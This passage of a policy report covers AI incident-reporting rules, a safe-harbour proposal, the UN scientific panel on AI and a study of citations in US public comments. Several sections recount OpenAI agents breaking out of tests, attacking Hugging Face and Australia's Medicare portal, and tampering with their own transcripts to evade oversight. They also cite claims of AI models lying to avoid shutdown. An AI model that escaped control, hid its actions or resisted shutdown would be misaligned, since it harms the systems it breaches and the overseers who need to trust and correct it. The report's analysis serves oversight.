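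The agencies say developers should notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised, comply with any legal duty to report, and voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. Developers should also tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, which could give them some force in court. NIST also plans to update its main guide to incident response, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that a new part may cover AI that malfunctions or takes unintended actions.

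### What Washington has asked for

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for this at its first formal meeting. Hoefer notes that it is looking at a broader range of events, including breaches and jailbreaks, than the agencies' guidance covers.

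The White House's demand to report "immediately" is stricter than any deadline in the state laws, but it is not a statute. Developers also need to know which events to report. A rule covering every jailbreak might have the larger companies sending reports constantly, while one limited to breaches of outside systems might not cover the event of 26 May.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in Congress, is more specific. The Commerce Department would designate models with potentially dangerous capabilities, and their developers would report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, according to a press release in the Gladewater Mirror. Reportable findings include attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. The department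 would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

None of these triggers requires injury. The bill, unlike California's law, could have covered the Hugging Face breach, because the agents tampered with their own transcripts, which would probably count as evading oversight. The bill's weakness is that it relies on the department to designate models. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model, which the department could not have designated without knowing it existed.

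### GovAI's seven recommendations

In GovAI's September brief, published a month before the federal guidance, Zaheed Kara argues that current regimes do not reliably ensure that companies report such incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that other developers learn from them.

| Recommendation | What 2026 offers in support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Include near misses | OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the breach | The number of reports |
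| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Most known incidents happened there | Reports would reveal details of unreleased models |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI set the dates that investigators could examine | Someone has to define "serious" and find qualified staff |
| Make agents easier to attribute | Hugging Face learned who had attacked it a week later | An escaped agent may discard its label |
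| Specify which data developers must keep | Most transcripts from the breach were incomplete | Storage costs and users' privacy |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI finished its own inquiry before telling Australia | Protection for careless companies |
| Require repair plans, check them and share lessons | OpenAI restarted its tests three days after an outage, and agents broke out again | Officials must be able to judge a repair |

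The recommendation on data should come first. Developers can comply before anything goes wrong, and nobody has to agree first on what counts as an incident. Without logs, there would also be little evidence for investigations and repair plans. Attribution looks weaker because it works best for agents that follow the rules. Records kept by the systems an agent passes through, such as those that helped link the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI, are more dependable than a label the agent carries.

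Extending the rules to near misses would not by itself settle the Hugging Face case. The agents broke into another company, so the breach was a near miss only in relation to the deaths and catastrophes in SB 53. A law that covered "near misses" without specifying the harm that was narrowly avoided would lead to the same argument. The federal definition of a control incident is a better trigger for reporting, because a developer can apply it by comparing what the agent did with what it was allowed to do.

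All seven recommendations address developers that can see what their models are doing. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that the developer of an open-weight model often can't. They want reporting duties to cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a system, and reporting criteria to depend on an agent's autonomy and tools instead of the computing power used in training. The hospital or its supplier might then have to report when the agent uses the stolen password.

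### Close calls and the risk of overload

Hoefer gives the main argument for collecting near misses, which is that they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, rather than what failed once in an accident. They also come earlier and in greater numbers than accidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

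A reporting rule could also overwhelm regulators with false alarms. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a month, of which 100 contain a near miss. If its monitor flags 90% of those and 0.5% of the other sessions, it produces 90 real alerts and about 5,000 false ones. If the law required a report on every alert, officials would have to read about 57 reports for each near miss they found. If the company first spent ten minutes checking each alert, the work would take about 850 hours a month, or five full-time employees. A large developer can afford that, and the regulator would then receive 90 useful reports.

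A sensible rule would therefore make companies sort incidents by severity and vary the detail they report accordingly. Developers could report each serious control incident within days, and send near misses every three months as a table of counts by type, with full descriptions of the worst few. If the table included the number of sessions, regulators could also calculate incident rates. But relying only on automated alerts would miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so employees and outsiders also need a way to report.

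An incident database could also leak, and a record of how agents escaped, including unrepaired flaws, would be very useful to a hostile government or a criminal gang. Regulators could reduce this risk by collecting the date, the type of failure and the parties affected immediately, and leaving the technical details with the developer until regulators need them. Victims would still have to be told. Australia, for example, needed to know that an agent had been inside its Medicare portal, even if it did not need the exact commands on the first day.

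### What a safe harbour should protect

A useful report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. National Law Review advises companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations, where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. This advice is reasonable for a client, but it could keep the most informative documents from NIST and other developers. Matias and Zhang also argue that New York's act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

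The Commission already states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protection is modest because a court could still use the facts in the report. A stronger safe harbour could bar the report itself from lawsuits for damages, while letting victims use their own logs and evidence they obtain elsewhere. The strongest would excuse the underlying conduct, so that a company that reported promptly could not be penalised for the incident.

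American aviation has used something close to that strongest version for decades, but only for close calls. Pilots can report them to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI would protect OpenAI if it promptly reported the message board in May, but it wouldn't cover the attack on Hugging Face in July.

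The comparison is imperfect because a pilot who reports a mistake risks losing a licence, while an AI company might treat immunity as a commercial asset. The company also faces less risk of punishment than a pilot. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own, and that developers mostly bear no responsibility for such attacks. Broad immunity would therefore remove some of the few legal risks developers still face, such as negligence lawsuits, which give them a reason to build secure test environments.

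A pilot scheme could start with near misses and protect only the contents of the report. A company would lose that protection if it reported late, left out facts it knew, or repeated a failure it had promised to fix. The scheme might not have brought earlier news of the Medicare portal breach, because it would not cover an actual breach of a government system. For such breaches, a deadline and a penalty are more likely to work than leniency.

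## Scientific panels and public comments: how evidence reaches policymakers

Ministers mostly see evidence that other people have selected and condensed, and few will ever read an AI agent's logs or the full results of a laboratory trial. Some of that evidence comes through panels of scientists, which summarise research for many governments at once. In the United States, anyone can also send a federal agency written comments on a rule it is considering. Both channels are open enough to examine. A panel has to find wording that its members can accept, but commenters can cite whatever supports their case.

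### How the two panels work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 cover many of the same topics, but the groups that produced them follow different procedures.

| | Bengio and colleagues | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the work | The nations at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, UK | The UN General Assembly |
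| Who takes part | Over 100 experts led by Bengio, with an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one person | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed for three years |
| Who controls the text | The experts | The panel's members |
| Policy advice | No specific recommendations | "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" |
| Updates | Major editions in 2025 and 2026 | A yearly report, with briefs on single topics in between |

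The UN panel's members have promised not to take instructions from any government, although Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund helped pay for the work. The General Assembly barred the panel from covering military AI, so its omission of autonomous weapons doesn't indicate how dangerous they are.

In describing its process, the panel mentions a three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones, but no search strategy or criteria for including studies. Researchers who write medical reviews usually state which databases they searched and why they rejected some of the studies they found. According to The National, the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa said that it was deliberately cautious and required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. That should keep out many weak claims, but it doesn't help an outsider check whether the members overlooked contrary evidence.

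The panel conveys uncertainty through words such as "may", ranges of forecasts, and a list of seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. These include how much AI helps people misuse biology and whether governance measures work. Unlike the UN's climate scientists, the panel did not adopt a fixed scale of confidence. Bengio and colleagues also grade evidence in prose, for instance by describing the evidence of harms from AI-generated media as robust.

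Disagreement among the UN panel's members is harder to see. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, so a reader cannot tell whether 39 of the 40 members accepted a given sentence or only 25. In a passage on elections, the panel writes that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference and others dispute this, but it doesn't name or count the experts on either side. The two international reports share Bengio's leadership, and the UN panel also cites Bengio and colleagues as its source for the evidence dilemma.

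The panel had a report ready three months after its first meeting, in time for a gathering of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. That is fast for a body of 40 people, but OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face ten days after publication. The panel says its next yearly report will inform a second gathering in May 2027. By then, if the trend the panel reports continues, AI systems will complete software tasks 2.7 to 5.7 times as long. Briefs could cover developments between the yearly reports. The panel's July list of topics for them, which it left open, includes the environment, child safety and financial markets but not loss of control over agents.

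### Advice from a body that may not advise

The ban on prescribing policy is hard to keep. The panel writes that AI agents are "a step change that demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. In both statements the panel takes a side on whether governments should do more, though it doesn't name a law.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and at least one newspaper went further than the panel did. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that part of the report's message was that "the cost of waiting is rising". The panel did not estimate that cost. The National wrote that the report urged governments to strengthen international cooperation, whereas the panel wrote that coordinated action on shared standards "could mitigate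 risks". Guterres may be right, but an official should not cite his view as a scientific finding.

### From an experiment to a headline

The claim that AI agents violate their instructions lost detail in much the same way. Here it is at four stages, starting with the version that most people heard:

1. Ressa told reporters that no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would do what people instruct them to do. In the press release, which Xinhua quotes, Bengio said that deceptive behaviour was increasingly well documented and that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm.
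2. In its executive summary, the panel writes that evidence of agents violating instructions is accumulating. It adds that AI systems in laboratories have been shown to "violate their safety instructions to avoid being shut down". It gives no reference for either statement.
3. In a later section on measurement, the panel refers to AI models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down", and gives one reference.
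4. That reference is *AI deception*, a survey that Park, Goldstein and colleagues published in 2024.

A survey collects other people's results, so the reader is still at least one step away from an experiment. By the second stage, the panel has left out which system researchers tested, what they told it, how often it disobeyed and how hard they tried to make it do so.

The researchers' instructions to the system matter most. A model that disables an off switch to finish its task has resisted control, but it has violated an instruction only if someone told it to allow the shutdown. A model can also deceive people without disobeying any order. The summary and the later section therefore make different claims, and an official would need different safeguards for each. Also, a survey from 2024 cannot show that evidence about the agents of 2026 is accumulating.

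The claim has held up well, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were exceeding their instructions. But nobody reading the report on 1 July could have known that, and an official who followed its references would have reached a two-year-old survey.

Figures can also change between the body of a report and its summary. In its chapter on the economy, the panel writes that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940 (p. 33). The summary changes the figure to "over 60%" and the starting year to 1945, and omits that the figure is for the United States. The error probably does little harm here, but officials are more likely to read the summary than the chapter.

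### What 2,664 comments contained

US federal agencies must generally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final rule. They also ask for comments earlier, as NTIA did on open-weight models. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence people submit in comments about AI.

The researchers searched the government's official journal for AI-related dockets, the files an agency opens for a proposed rule or a request for information. They kept 40 that were closely related to AI and had led to a published response, such as a guidance document. These dockets had received 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates and files they could not read. That left 2,664, about a fifth of the total.

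A language model then extracted the citations. The researchers checked its output against 101 comments in which they had marked the sentences containing citations by hand. It found 90% of the marked sentences, and 82% of the sentences it extracted were correct. The researchers sorted the 26,540 sources into websites (54%), research articles (20%), government documents (19%) and legal sources (6%).

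Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers used a statistical model that compares comments of equal length. They estimate that a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations. The model also allows for differences between dockets and for organisations that comment repeatedly. The last column below applies the ratios to a business comment of typical length, which has about four citations.

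| Commenter | Citations compared with a business (95% interval) | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 (1.74 to 3.32) | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 (1.83 to 2.95) | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 (1.29 to 3.59) | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 (1.33 to 2.08) | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 (0.48 to 0.79) | 2.5 |

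The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited about 3.3 times as many legal sources and 2.3 times as many government documents as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally and leave the legal argument to their associations. If so, assessing firms separately from their associations understates how much evidence industry submits as a whole.

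More than half of the 779 commenters in one part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once. Of these, 38 made 54.8% of all such self-citations, or about 55 each. They included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions, so the practice was not limited to industry. Some of the 38 may comment often. An organisation's own work can also be the best evidence available. For example, the team behind the laboratory trial of novices would have good reason to cite that trial if it wrote to an agency about biological weapons.

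### What a citation count misses

A comment that cites one randomised trial can be more valuable than one that cites ten news articles, but a citation count would rank the second comment higher. Tran and colleagues did not examine why people cited each source, and someone may cite a paper only to attack it. They also could not measure whether any citation affected a rule, because many of the dockets have not led to a rule.

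Tran and colleagues take their title from a distinction in the study of science policy between honest brokers and issue advocates. An honest broker presents evidence that keeps a range of policies open, while an issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice to a favoured one. The paper describes civil society groups as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source, and businesses as issue advocates because they cite fewer. The data don't support these labels, because they don't record what policy any comment favours. A campaign group could cite research, statutes and government reports in equal measure to support a single ban.

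The count also excludes evidence that has no citation. Suppose an agency is writing a rule on AI agents in hospitals. A university submits ten published articles about hidden instructions, and the developer of one agent submits a single sentence saying that its agent obeyed such an instruction in 2% of internal tests. The developer's figure would not be counted, though it may be the evidence the agency most needs. The agency also has no way to check it.

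### Information capture

Information capture occurs when companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the technical information they supply. Tran and colleagues expected that if this happened through public comments, businesses would submit more technical evidence than others. Businesses submitted less, so they find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone.

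The study is useful because it tests a common suspicion against a large body of documents. But the researchers removed reports and papers attached to the comments, to concentrate on what people cited directly. A company that wanted to overwhelm an agency with technical detail might well put it in an attachment. The study is therefore better evidence of how commenters argue than of how much information they send.

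Commenters who are rarely cited may still influence a rule. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also describe Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies may cite a comment to show a court that they considered it.

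Tran and colleagues list lobbying, testimony to Congress and the media as other ways companies reach policymakers. They also note that AI firms fund academic research and control much of the data and computing power it needs. Control of the data could affect every channel, because a scientific panel, a university and a campaign group could all cite in good faith what developers release and still give regulators an incomplete picture.

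A stronger test would be to trace particular claims from comments, meetings and testimony into the text of a rule. Even then, a rule that matches a company's wishes would not prove regulatory capture, because the company might have been right.

### Agreed evidence or recent evidence

Of the 4,451 citations to research articles whose status Tran and colleagues could establish, 41.9% were to preprints, papers published before other experts have reviewed them. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Of the 921 different preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. The rest are not necessarily wrong, since many were recent and some researchers never submit their work elsewhere.

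"Honest Brokers in AI Regulation" is a preprint and contains inconsistencies that a careful reviewer would have found. The text describes 40 dockets, but the table for one of the main models lists only 26, even though it covers all 2,664 comments. The researchers give the universities' advantage in citing research as 7.84 in one place and 8.16 in another. They also write that businesses cite their own research most often, but their figures show that 40% of the research cited by universities was the universities' own, compared with 16% for businesses. These problems do not overturn the main results, but an official who quoted the sentence about businesses would repeat a mistake.

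Peer review catches some errors of this kind, but reviewers rarely repeat an experiment. Review also takes time, and because the systems change every few months, findings can be out of date by the time they are published. This was true of the journal survey behind the UN panel's claim about shutdown. A preprint about the latest agents might have avoided that problem, but its findings might have been wrong.

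Scientific panels also use preprints. The UN panel cites UK AISI's study of its practice network as a preprint, and its references list five of the eight works it cites on the problems of measuring AI as preprints. One of those five is the report by Bengio and colleagues, which over 100 experts helped to write, so the label "preprint" is a poor guide to how much checking a document has had. A panel adds the judgement of people who have read widely and have to persuade one another. That judgement is valuable for a question such as whether AI agents can defy instructions at all, where many results point the same way. It is less useful for a question about one model released last month, which the panel may never have discussed.

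An official can use both preprints and panel reports, for different purposes. A worrying preprint is a good reason to ask the developer for its data, or to pay a second team to repeat the test. If the data or the second test confirms the result, the official has stronger evidence months before a panel could include it in a report. If the official waits for the panel, the tested model may no longer be in use.

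### Six checks on a claim about AI risk

An official with only a few minutes can learn a lot by asking six questions. The table applies them to the UN panel's sentence about AI systems that avoid shutdown and to the outside investigators' finding that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

| Question | The panel's sentence on shutdown | The investigators' finding on Hugging Face |
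|---|---|---|
| Source: who produced the result, who paid, and can I read the original? | No reference in the summary; a survey from 2024 in a later section | The investigators' own report; no fee, but free use of OpenAI's models |
| Access: what could the researchers see, and who decided? | Not given | About 1,300 transcripts from a period that OpenAI chose |
| Model version: which system, with which safeguards? | Not given | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards off |
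| Comparison group: what happened without the suspected cause? | Not given | None; nobody has rerun the agents with only solvable tasks |
| Uncertainty: how far off could the figure be? | No figure | Possibly dozens of agents |
| Independent replication: has anyone else found the same thing? | Not given | Hugging Face's records confirm a large attack; nobody has repeated the test |

A gap in the table shows the official what to ask for next, but the claim may still be true. Some gaps matter more than others for a given claim. The records directly establish that the agents attacked Hugging Face, so the missing comparison group weakens only the claim that impossible tasks caused the attack. For the panel's sentence, the official should ask for the source first, because the original experiment would probably answer most of the other questions.
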